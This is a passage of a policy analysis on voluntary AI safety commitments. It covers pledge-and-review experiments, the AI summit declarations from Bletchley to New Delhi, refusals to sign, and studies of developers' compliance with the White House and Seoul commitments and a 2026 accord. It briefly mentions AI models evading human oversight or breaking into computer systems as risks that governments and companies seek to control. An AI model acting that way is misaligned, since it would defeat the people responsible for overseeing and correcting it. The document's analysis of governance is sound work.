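Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment on pledge and review tested whether criticism from other players could get people to keep their promises. The Paris Agreement relies on a similar process, in which countries set their own targets and then examine one another's progress. The researchers put 195 students into 39 groups of five. Each player proposed a target for the group, and the median proposal became the target. Players then pledged individual contributions and made their contributions in two stages. The targets and pledges were not binding, but all players saw one another's.

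In three of the four versions, players also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient). They did so after the pledges, between the two stages of contributions, or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

Review raised promises more clearly than it raised contributions. Players pledged more in all three versions with grades, although some of the differences were only weakly significant. Contributions rose most when players knew they would receive grades at the end, averaging 19% more than without review, and the risk of disaster fell from 84% to 62%. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance at the 10% level (P = 0.112). In the other two versions, contributions did not differ significantly from those without review.

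The grades worked indirectly, by leading players to propose higher targets. Higher targets were associated with higher pledges, which raised expectations of what others would give. Other things being equal, players contributed 0.77 chips more for each additional chip they expected the others to give on average, but only 0.31 more for each additional chip they pledged themselves. A promise may therefore matter more because it changes what other people expect than because it influences the person who makes it.

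Players noticed broken promises. Before anyone had contributed, players who pledged more got better grades. At the end, they got worse grades than players who had pledged less and contributed the same amount. But players graded themselves more generously than their peers graded them, and those with a more flattering view of themselves did not behave differently afterwards.

| | Groups giving 75 chips or more | Groups giving 51 to 74 | Groups giving 50 or fewer |
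|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 11 | 22 | 6 |
| Average target | 93.6 | 91.4 | 85.3 |
| Average total pledged | 91.4 | 84.6 | 74.5 |
| Average first-stage contribution per player | 12.6 | 9.2 | 5.8 |
| Average number of early free riders | 0.09 | 0.41 | 1.66 |

Even the worst groups pledged nearly 75 chips on average, enough to give them about an even chance of avoiding disaster. They differed most sharply from the best groups in how they behaved early on. Barrett and Dannenberg counted anyone who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage as a free rider, and found that one or two free riders virtually guaranteed a bad result. Besides holding back their own chips, free riders led conditional cooperators to contribute less in the second stage. An early, visible safeguard by a leading developer might have the opposite effect, as early offers from rich players did in Tavoni and colleagues'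 experiment.

Evidence from other versions of pledge and review is mixed. Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Can the Paris Agreement deliver ambitious climate cooperation?*, found that pledge and review did not improve cooperation, though they thought it could act as a safeguard. They also found that having groups start with an easier problem did not build greater trust, which counts against the hope that developers who start with easy commitments will naturally move on to harder ones. In a test of a simplified bargaining version, however, pledge and review increased efficiency in every setting, possibly because conditional cooperators could learn without risk how cooperative their partners were.

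### Would binding promises be less ambitious?

Political scientists have a similar debate about agreements between governments. These agreements differ in how strongly they oblige states, how precisely they define the required conduct, and how much authority they give to third parties. Scholars call an agreement soft law if it is weak on one or more of these dimensions. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues set out the dimensions in an article reprinted in *International Law and International Relations* (Simmons and Steinberg, 2007).

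In *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?*, Lipson (1991) argues that governments choose informal agreements to avoid visible pledges and the obstacles of ratification, move quickly, and stay free to change or renounce what they agreed. He stresses that an informal agreement can be important, citing the one that ended the Cuban missile crisis. He also calls the term "binding agreement" a misleading exaggeration in international affairs, because states have to enforce treaties themselves. On this view, a treaty differs from an informal promise mainly in how much reputation a state stakes on keeping it.

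Being able to leave could make parties willing to promise more. Suppose a developer would gain 3 from an agreement to delay releases and would probably lose 2, but there is a 10% chance that a rival's breakthrough would raise the loss to 20. If the developer could never leave, it would expect a net loss of 0.8, so it would refuse to sign. If it could leave when the breakthrough came, it would expect a net gain of 0.9, so it would sign. A non-binding text could therefore include a delay that nobody would accept in a binding one. But the developer would abandon the delay as soon as a rival pulled ahead, which may be when the other parties most need it to keep its promise.

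Lipson recognises that flexibility makes informal agreements easier to abandon. Skipping ratification also skips a public debate that could bring together the officials and private groups whose support would later sustain the agreement. A chief executive who signs a pledge without consulting the staff who must carry it out may similarly lack their support later.

A less favourable explanation is that parties choose non-binding promises when they do not intend to change. Accepting a treaty can signal that a state is serious, so preferring something weaker may signal that it is not. Soft law could also get in the way of stronger rules. *Hard Vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) treats binding and non-binding rules as potential antagonists, as well as alternatives and complements. For example, a government might cite developers' voluntary promises as a reason not to legislate.

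### Why compliance cannot settle the argument

Parties may have a good record of compliance because an ambitious promise changed their behaviour, or because an easy one required only what they already did. In the following example, two groups of developers would each run three safety tests a year without an agreement.

| | Tests promised | Tests run | Promise kept? | Additional tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
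| Easy promise | 3 | 3 | Yes | 0 |
| Ambitious promise | 10 | 8 | No | 5 |

A compliance record would favour an easy promise over an ambitious one, even if only the ambitious one led to more testing. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom criticised the evidence that states usually comply with treaties on these grounds, and added that self-interest and enforcement both matter when states do not comply. Abram and Antonia Chayes, who treated a tendency to comply as a useful starting assumption, had themselves argued that nobody can verify the general level of compliance empirically. They also held that many breaches are not deliberate cheating, so a low compliance rate is ambiguous too.

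To measure what a promise changed, researchers need to know what the parties would have done without it. Comparing companies that signed with companies that refused is a poor substitute, because companies already planning to test their models may be the most willing to sign. Comparing a company's conduct before and after signing is more informative, but new laws or more dangerous models could also explain a change. Experiments provide a cleaner comparison. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, players gave less than they pledged both with and without review, but review at the end may have increased what they gave. Checking only whether players kept their pledges would miss that possible effect.

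### Which laboratory conditions hold for developers

Developers meet repeatedly over years and can respond to one another. Their executives can also talk face to face, the form of communication that worked best in Balliet's review. In the pledge-and-review experiment, students played once for money with people identified only by a letter. The main difference that could make promises less effective among developers is that a developer may expect to win the race outright. If it thinks its rivals will soon be unable to retaliate, future contact gives it little reason to keep a promise.

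AI developers can see only part of what their rivals do. Releases are public, but much of a model's training, testing and internal use is not. The students in the pledge-and-review game saw every chip the others gave. In other experiments on shared resources, groups that could communicate had more trouble developing effective arrangements when they knew less about one another's actions. Barrett and Dannenberg note that countries made climate pledges in different units, which made it hard to judge whether similar countries were promising similar sacrifices. The Seoul promise not to deploy models whose risks a company cannot "sufficiently" mitigate is even harder to compare because it has no unit of measurement.

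Nobody knows the danger threshold for AI, and developers disagree about whether there is one, so they lack even an agreed range like that in Barrett and Dannenberg's game. In another experiment, groups did especially badly when they knew neither the threshold nor how likely it was to lie at any given point, although early contributions and a willingness to share the burden equally helped. Developers could write a definite limit into an agreement, such as a score on a test of hacking ability above which they would delay release. That would make a breach easier to identify, but unlike a player who fell one chip short of a known threshold, a company that went slightly over the limit would not expect an immediate disaster.

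## What happens when some refuse to sign or walk out?

A party that dislikes an agreement can leave the negotiations, refuse to sign, or withdraw after joining. In November 2024, Argentina withdrew its delegates from the UN climate conference in Baku during the talks. In February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the declaration at an AI summit in Paris. In January 2026, the United States left the Paris climate agreement.

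A party that leaves during a negotiation gives up its say over the text, but the others still have time to adjust. A party that refuses to sign the finished text is too late to change it, although negotiators may have weakened it beforehand to try to avoid a refusal. A party that withdraws after signing can hurt the remaining members most, because they may already have made sacrifices expecting everyone to do their part.

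### What a threat to leave is worth

A developer's threat to leave is credible only if the developer would be better off outside the agreement. The threat gives it bargaining power only if the others would lose something by going ahead without that developer. They then have to choose between a weaker agreement and one with fewer members.

Suppose each country's developers create risk in proportion to their share of frontier development. A strict agreement would remove 80% of the risk created by the developers it covers, and a weak one would remove 30%. One country will sign only the weak agreement.

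| Reluctant country's share of frontier development | Total risk removed by the strict text without it | Total risk removed by the weak text with it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64% | 30% |
| 50% | 40% | 30% |
| 70% | 24% | 30% |
| 90% | 8% | 30% |

If a country is reluctant to sign, the others should weaken the text to keep it in only if it has more than 62.5% of frontier development. American developers lead the field, so the United States could probably demand large concessions, while Britain could demand very few. But if the weakened text commits developers only to what they already do, it removes no risk, and the others should go ahead without the reluctant country, whatever its share of frontier development.

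The others also can't be sure whether a threat is a bluff. An actual refusal makes the next threat easier to believe, so a government that refuses can win concessions later even if it gains nothing at the time.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have issued a declaration at each of four AI summits since 2023. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park that November. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They agreed to study the risks together and develop their own policies, but set no limits on developers.

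At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could evade human oversight or help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They planned to identify thresholds at which the risk would be severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, according to the texts in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Only ten countries and the EU signed the separate leaders' declaration.

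The thresholds do not appear in the statement from the Paris summit of February 2025 (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Its signatories noted the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul, but the only risks they mentioned were to "information integrity". Most of the statement concerns jobs, energy, access to AI and the gap between rich and poor countries.

In the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, governments at the fourth summit recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of security in AI systems, but did not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control.

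| Summit | Signatories | US | UK | China | Severe risks from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Warning of catastrophic harm |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | Plan for thresholds |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | No | Yes | None mentioned |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | Yes | None mentioned |

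Counts of the Paris signatories vary, and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64. A government's name may be missing from a list because it objected, sent nobody with authority to sign, or stayed away. For example, China, Brazil and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley text but are absent from the Seoul ministers' list, which gives no reason.

### Two refusals for different reasons

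The EU's member governments had all approved the Paris text by February 6, four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). The United States and Britain therefore turned down a text that those governments had already accepted.

A British government spokesperson said the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The government said it agreed with much of the declaration, and it signed other agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found it hard to identify exactly what the government disagreed with.

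The Law Gazette pointed out that the United States gave no official reasons for not signing. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit* mentions reports that American officials disliked the wording on "sustainable and inclusive AI". Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry but also wanted international rules that would help the technology develop.

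If Britain and the United States meant what they said, no single revision would have satisfied both. More detail on global governance might have won over Britain but pushed the United States further away. Downing Street denied that it was following the United States, but UKAI, a British trade body, welcomed the refusal partly because it would preserve opportunities to work with American partners.

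### Did negotiators weaken the text to win them back?

Both governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, and its wording suited the United States much better. It drops the words "inclusive", "sustainable", "safety", "risk" and "governance", and uses "voluntary" ten times, compared with once in the Paris statement. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026). Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reads the American endorsement as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal institutions.

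The text became weaker as the United States returned. But the loss of the Seoul thresholds was at least as important, and the United States did not sign the statement that dropped them. French officials may have softened that statement in a failed attempt to keep the United States among the signatories, though the new administration had been in office for only three weeks when the summit opened.

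Changes of government explain part of the pattern. The Biden administration endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts, and the Trump administration refused to sign the Paris one. In Britain, a Conservative government hosted the Bletchley summit, and the Labour government that replaced it refused to sign in Paris.

The hosts also had different priorities. France gave more attention to public-interest AI and energy use. India shifted the focus towards development, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Thirty-six countries that had not signed in Paris signed the New Delhi text. Most of them have no frontier developers, so they may care more about access to AI than about limiting the most advanced models.

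Britain's return is harder to attribute to a concession. The New Delhi text has nothing on global governance, so Britain's stated objection to the Paris text should have applied even more strongly. Perhaps that objection was never the main one, or Britain did not want to stand apart once the United States had agreed to sign.

The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) reproduces a revised draft dated nine days before the declaration. The draft's paragraph on security is identical to the final version, so leaders did not weaken it at the summit itself. Earlier drafts, with a record of who asked for each change, would be better evidence of whether anyone had weakened it to satisfy the United States.

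Most countries did not follow the United States when it refused to sign in Paris. Of the 28 countries that had endorsed the Bletchley text, 22 signed in Paris and 26 endorsed the later New Delhi declaration. The New Delhi declaration had wider support than any earlier agreement, but a developer could comply with it without changing anything.

### A proposed pact on human control

Britain has since returned to the question of control. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" under which humans would always keep control of AI systems. He wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to sign it at a summit in November 2027, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He cited advice from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute believes,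 though it is highly uncertain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them.

10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should report risks and incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. AI should also serve the public good and stay out of the hands of criminals and other bad actors. Burnham has not proposed a penalty for countries or companies that fall short.

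Hassabis endorsed the call the same day, according to an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan. On December 4, King Charles III launched a separate set of principles at Buckingham Palace. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia attended. The principles include shared responsibility for foreseeable harms, but their drafters did not intend them to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

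The United States may refuse again. A White House official said in September the United States would press G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). The G20 works by consensus, so the United States can keep anything it dislikes out of a joint text.

A senior figure familiar with the British discussions told Politico that the likely approach was almost a coalition of the willing, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. Such a coalition could avoid an American veto, but the same article argues that Burnham needs both the United States and China. Nearly all the developers the compact would be meant to restrain are based in those two countries. If he keeps both countries in by asking only for a general statement about human control, most developers could claim they already comply.

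As of early December 2026, the compact was still a British proposal without an agreed text. Enikos expected Burnham to begin private talks after the December G20 summit in Miami rather than make a major move there. Burnham accepts that the world cannot wait until November 2027 to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures and scientists asked for international "red lines" on AI by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* predicted at the time that American opposition would make concrete action unlikely, and so far it has been right.

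### Meta, xAI and the European code

Companies have faced a similar choice in Europe, but the law still applied to those that refused to sign. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models, with separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The EU's AI Act imposes duties in these areas on every company that offers such models in Europe. Signing the code gives companies a recognised way to show that they are meeting those duties.

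Meta declined to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It called the copyright provisions an overreach and said other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation.

Neither refusal spread to the other leading American developers. After Meta said it would not sign, Anthropic and Google announced that they would, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed as well. The Commission did not reopen the code to win Meta over, and had little need to, because Meta still had to obey the Act.

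The Commission said that xAI would have to show by other means that it met its duties on transparency and copyright. It also warned that companies outside the code could expect more requests for information. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the Commission could not fine model developers under it until August 2026. For the first year, refusing to sign therefore meant only more paperwork and uncertainty under these rules.

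Meta and xAI had both signed the Seoul commitments, which they may have found easier to accept because no regulator could enforce them. But the European code also covers matters that the Seoul commitments do not, such as copyright, and xAI accepted the part on safety. This suggests that negotiators can keep a reluctant company in a safety agreement by separating safety from other disputes.

The code is poor evidence that developers will agree without enforcement, since a company that did not sign would still have faced the regulator. It does suggest that a bloc with few frontier developers of its own can influence foreign developers that want to sell to its citizens.

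### Going ahead without the major powers

In the 1990s, governments that wanted to ban landmines had to choose between a broad agreement and a strict one. They had been negotiating under a UN convention on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus. In 1996, those talks produced new restrictions on antipersonnel mines but no ban. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside the convention, with a deadline of December 1997.

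The rules for the final talks in Oslo allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea. The other governments refused to weaken the text, and the United States did not sign. In December 1997, 122 countries signed a complete ban.

More than 160 countries joined the treaty banning antipersonnel mines, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not. The treaty may still have influenced some countries that stayed out. The United States hardly used antipersonnel mines in the decades that followed, although it had stopped exporting them in 1992, before the treaty existed. In 2024, it supplied them to Ukraine.

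Russia's absence did more damage. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland all moved to leave the treaty, citing the military threat from Russia. The first four recommended withdrawal together, and Finland announced its decision two weeks later. These countries had stayed in the treaty for years without Russia, and moved to leave only after its invasion of Ukraine made its absence look more dangerous. AI developers that accept a burdensome limit could likewise reconsider if a company outside the agreement began to catch up with them.

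Norway led a similar process on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, after talks under the same UN convention stalled in 2006. In Dublin in 2008, 107 countries adopted a ban. Britain had wanted to keep some of its stocks but gave them up during the negotiation, so going ahead can also win over a hesitant government. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but members still made a concession to America's allies by allowing joint military operations with countries that had not signed.

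In 2011, the United States and other governments tried to agree on weaker limits under the original convention. About 50 countries objected that these limits would legitimise weapons that the new treaty banned, and the attempt failed. A strict agreement among some countries can therefore make it harder to reach a weaker one that includes every country. This is a gain if the weaker agreement would have changed little, and a loss if it would have restrained the largest users.

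Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention, have gone differently. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the same convention, where any member can block a result. In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the UN General Assembly for a resolution calling for further consultations, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. Yet by the end of 2025, no group of governments had begun to negotiate a separate treaty.

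Countries may have less to gain from a ban on autonomous weapons than from a ban on landmines. Clearing its own minefields protects a country's people whatever Russia does, but giving up autonomous weapons does little to protect them from a rival that keeps such weapons.

AI safety commitments can achieve something even if some companies or countries refuse to join, as the landmine treaty did, but not if one careless developer can cause a disaster for everyone. In that case, a pact on human control without the United States and China would offer little protection, unless its members could use access to their markets to influence American and Chinese companies.

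### Staying after a large member leaves

Donald Trump announced in 2017 that the United States, the world's second-largest emitter of carbon dioxide, would leave the Paris climate agreement. The withdrawal took effect in November 2020, and the country rejoined under Joe Biden three months later. It left again in January 2026, after Trump returned to office.

No other country followed the United States in its first withdrawal. Syria and Nicaragua joined the agreement in the months after Trump's announcement. Because the agreement lets each country set its own target, a government that saw its efforts as part of a bargain with the United States could do less without leaving. The membership was durable, but this does not show that countries kept making the same effort.

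Withdrawal also had a more direct financial cost. Under Barack Obama, the United States had pledged $3 billion to a fund that helps poorer countries limit emissions and adapt to climate change, but it had paid only $1 billion when Trump stopped the payments. Developers that relied on a wealthy rival to compensate them for a costly safeguard could similarly lose that money if the rival left.

The slow US exit from the Paris Agreement gave the other members time to respond. Members could not give notice of withdrawal in the agreement's first three years and then had to wait another year to leave, so the withdrawal announced in 2017 took effect only in 2020. By the second US withdrawal, only the one-year wait remained. AI developers could write a notice period into their own agreement, but even a few months may be too long for a company that fears losing its lead. Without enforcement, that company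 could stop complying on the day it gave notice.

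## Have AI developers kept their voluntary commitments?

A developer that finds a commitment inconvenient can remain a signatory and do less than it promised, and outsiders may never find out. Groups of AI companies have made at least four joint sets of safety commitments since 2023: two at the White House, one at the Seoul summit and one in China. None of the four gives a public authority the power to inspect a company's records, so most of the evidence on compliance comes from documents that the companies chose to publish.

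### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI made the same commitments in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

The companies promised to red-team their models, which means deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses. They said they would share information about risks with governments and one another, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

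The July text covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and any other model already released. A signatory that never trained a model beyond that level would have had no obligations under it. For the September group, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's own best model. The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

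Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They turned the wording of the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point for each indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

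The scoring required a lot of interpretation. For example, the companies had promised to empower their trust and safety teams, which deal with misuse of their products, but the text doesn't define "empowering". The researchers looked for a named team and some sign that it had adequate resources or the authority to act, and only Google and Inflection met both criteria.

The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, while Apple scored lowest, at 13%. Scores also varied widely between commitments.

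| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Publish capabilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
| Study risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-team models | 3 | 35% |
| Apply AI to society's problems | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% |

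The 17% average for protecting model weights includes a zero for Palantir, one of 11 companies with that score. But one of the paper's tables gives Palantir full marks, which would raise the average to 23% and leave ten companies at zero. Weight protection has the lowest score either way.

The 92% score for labelling is too high because half of the companies received credit for it without making models that produce sound or images. The eight that did make such models averaged about 84%. Without the labelling commitment, the overall average would be about 47%.

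Companies did best on steps that required little of them. All 16 published what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. All 16 had also joined a forum for sharing information, a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, which is a government body. But only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the institute access to their models. They were also the only ones to show that their red-teaming covered every kind of risk listed in the commitments.

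### Early signatories and the Frontier Model Forum

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence before the scoring ended, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing business better.

Scores differ even more sharply between members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced AI, and other companies. The six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

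These two comparisons largely overlap, because the July 2023 group consisted of all six Forum members and Inflection. Inflection scored 37%, below the average for the September group, which suggests that signing early did little by itself, though one company is weak evidence. The Forum may have helped its members comply, since it publishes technical reports partly for that purpose. Its members are also mostly very large or well-funded companies, which can afford staff to write and publish safety documents.

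### What the scores leave out

A zero means that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence, so a company could keep its promise and still score zero. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Secrecy about weight protection may even be sensible, because a detailed account of a company's defences could help a thief. A developer that sells access to private models also has a strong commercial reason to guard them, even without a promise to the White House. The 17% score is therefore probably due to limited disclosure at least as much as to poor protection. But Wang and colleagues point out that each of the three indicators on weight protection was met by at least one company, so others could probably disclose more without harm.

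A point can be misleading too. Each indicator is scored one or zero, so a company that red-teams a model for a week can earn as much credit as one that does so for six months. The researchers also gave credit for helpful steps even if the company did something else that undermined those steps. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected.

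Companies' own claims of compliance are even less reliable. Meta said it had fulfilled the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited a programme that pays people to find security flaws, but didn't say whether the programme covered its AI systems. Anthropic did better by publishing a page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each. Outsiders can use the page to see which claims to check, though it doesn't prove that the company has kept its promises.

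The commitments also depended on an administration that lost power. After the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would continue to honour the commitments, and *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that only some explicitly said they would. Anthropic and Microsoft, two of the highest scorers, declined to comment. Inflection said its commitments remained, although Wang and colleagues could document only 11 of its 30 indicators. Both refusals to comment and public assurances are therefore poor evidence of whether a company is complying.

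### Twelve policies from twenty companies

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 included a promise that was easier to check. Each signatory would publish a safety framework explaining how it would evaluate its models for severe risks and what it would do about them. The frameworks were due before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Sixteen companies signed at Seoul and four joined later.

Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a policy by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a research organisation that tests AI models, and it had proposed policies of this kind in 2023. METR had also counted twelve in March 2025, so eight signatories missed the deadline and still had not published a policy nine months later.

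METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names the companies without a frontier safety policy. IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing that METR counted. These six include all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu). DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 does not change the count, because DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments.

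The signatories promised to publish a policy and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks. METR's comparison shows how many companies included the second promise in their policies.

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on the use of a released model | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability levels that trigger new safeguards | 9 |
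| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

By the end of 2025, only six of the 20 signatories had published a policy with conditions for halting both development and deployment, the two halves of the undertaking. The six were Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's policy had no conditions for halting either.

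These figures cover what companies wrote, which is weaker evidence than what they did. A company might halt a dangerous project without having a written condition for doing so, or ignore a condition it had written. Such a condition would be tested only when a model became too dangerous to release and the company had a commercial reason to release it anyway.

### Promises too vague to break

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, examined the content of the same twelve companies' policies more closely. It scored each policy against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed serious risks for decades.

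Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve policies on each criterion would score 54%.

| Part of the policy | Median | Combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible and who checks them | 20% | 75% |
| What the company does to reduce risk | 21% | 54% |
| How it identifies risks | 16% | 47% |
| How it measures risks and sets limits | 17% | 39% |

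The researchers scored what the policies committed companies to do against a standard that nobody at Seoul had agreed to meet, so a score of 18% doesn't mean that companies kept 18% of their promises. This is why Anthropic could score 80% on the White House commitments and only 34% here. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

The 54% is harder for companies to explain away. Every practice that counts towards it already appears in some competitor's policy, so none is obviously impractical. Adopting all of them would cost more than adopting any one, but the largest gap is in governance, where companies can borrow established methods from other industries. For example, most policies don't describe a senior executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

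The wording of the policies makes compliance hard to judge. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. All of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity.

Suppose one company promises to delay any model that helps beginners complete more than half the steps in a test of weapon-making. Another promises to consider a delay if the risk is severe. If both release a model that helps with 60% of the steps, only the first has broken its promise, although the models are equally dangerous. The second company may keep a perfect compliance record because no release would clearly break its promise.

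Several companies also judged their models' risk relative to competitors' models. If each company promises only that its models will add little to the risk from existing ones, a single dangerous release loosens the limits on all the others. DeepSeek's later policy has a similar weakness, since its lowest tier covers models less capable than the strongest open-weight model available.

A company can avoid breaking its policy by changing it first. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. A company might have a good reason for such a change, for example if a test turned out to be useless. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a change was justified unless companies publish and explain their changes.

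The Seoul commitments gained broad support partly because they let each company write its own policy. Twelve very different policies can all fulfill a promise to publish one, so the commitments did more to get companies to describe their plans than to make those plans demanding.

### The Chinese commitments of 2024

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed AI Safety Commitments organised by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised to red-team their models, be open about what their most advanced models could do, and give staff responsibility for safety. Much of this resembles what companies had promised at the Seoul summit seven months earlier.

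Only three of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments are Chinese, so at least 14 of the 17 that signed the Chinese commitments had not joined the Seoul ones. The similarity between the two texts suggests that Chinese and Western developers can accept much the same promises when nobody enforces them. It doesn't show that they could agree on a single text that required either side to give something up.

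Compliance is harder to assess than for the White House commitments. The closest evidence is SemiAnalysis's finding that nine Chinese developers had published safety results for only 31 of 857 models. That share is low given the promise of openness, but the count includes models from as early as 2021, more than three years before the commitments. DeepSeek took two years after signing to publish its safety policy.

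### The White House Accord of 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of September 2026, had fewer signatories than any of the earlier sets of commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and all six had already joined the Seoul commitments, either at Seoul or later. According to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the other executives agreed to the Accord, but neither company signed.

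The Accord describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment, particularly for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and make sure they don't break into computer systems. An internal team checks whether these controls work, and so does an external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

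If companies carry this out, it would address some of the worst weaknesses Stelling and colleagues found, including the lack of internal audit and independent oversight. On these points, the Accord goes further than most of the Seoul policies.

But the Accord sets no penalties, and Donald Trump described it only as "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that it also creates no common auditor and specifies no single method of testing. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards. Each could hire an auditor that suits it and have that auditor apply a standard the signatories wrote themselves. Six favourable reports would then be hard to compare and might mean little.

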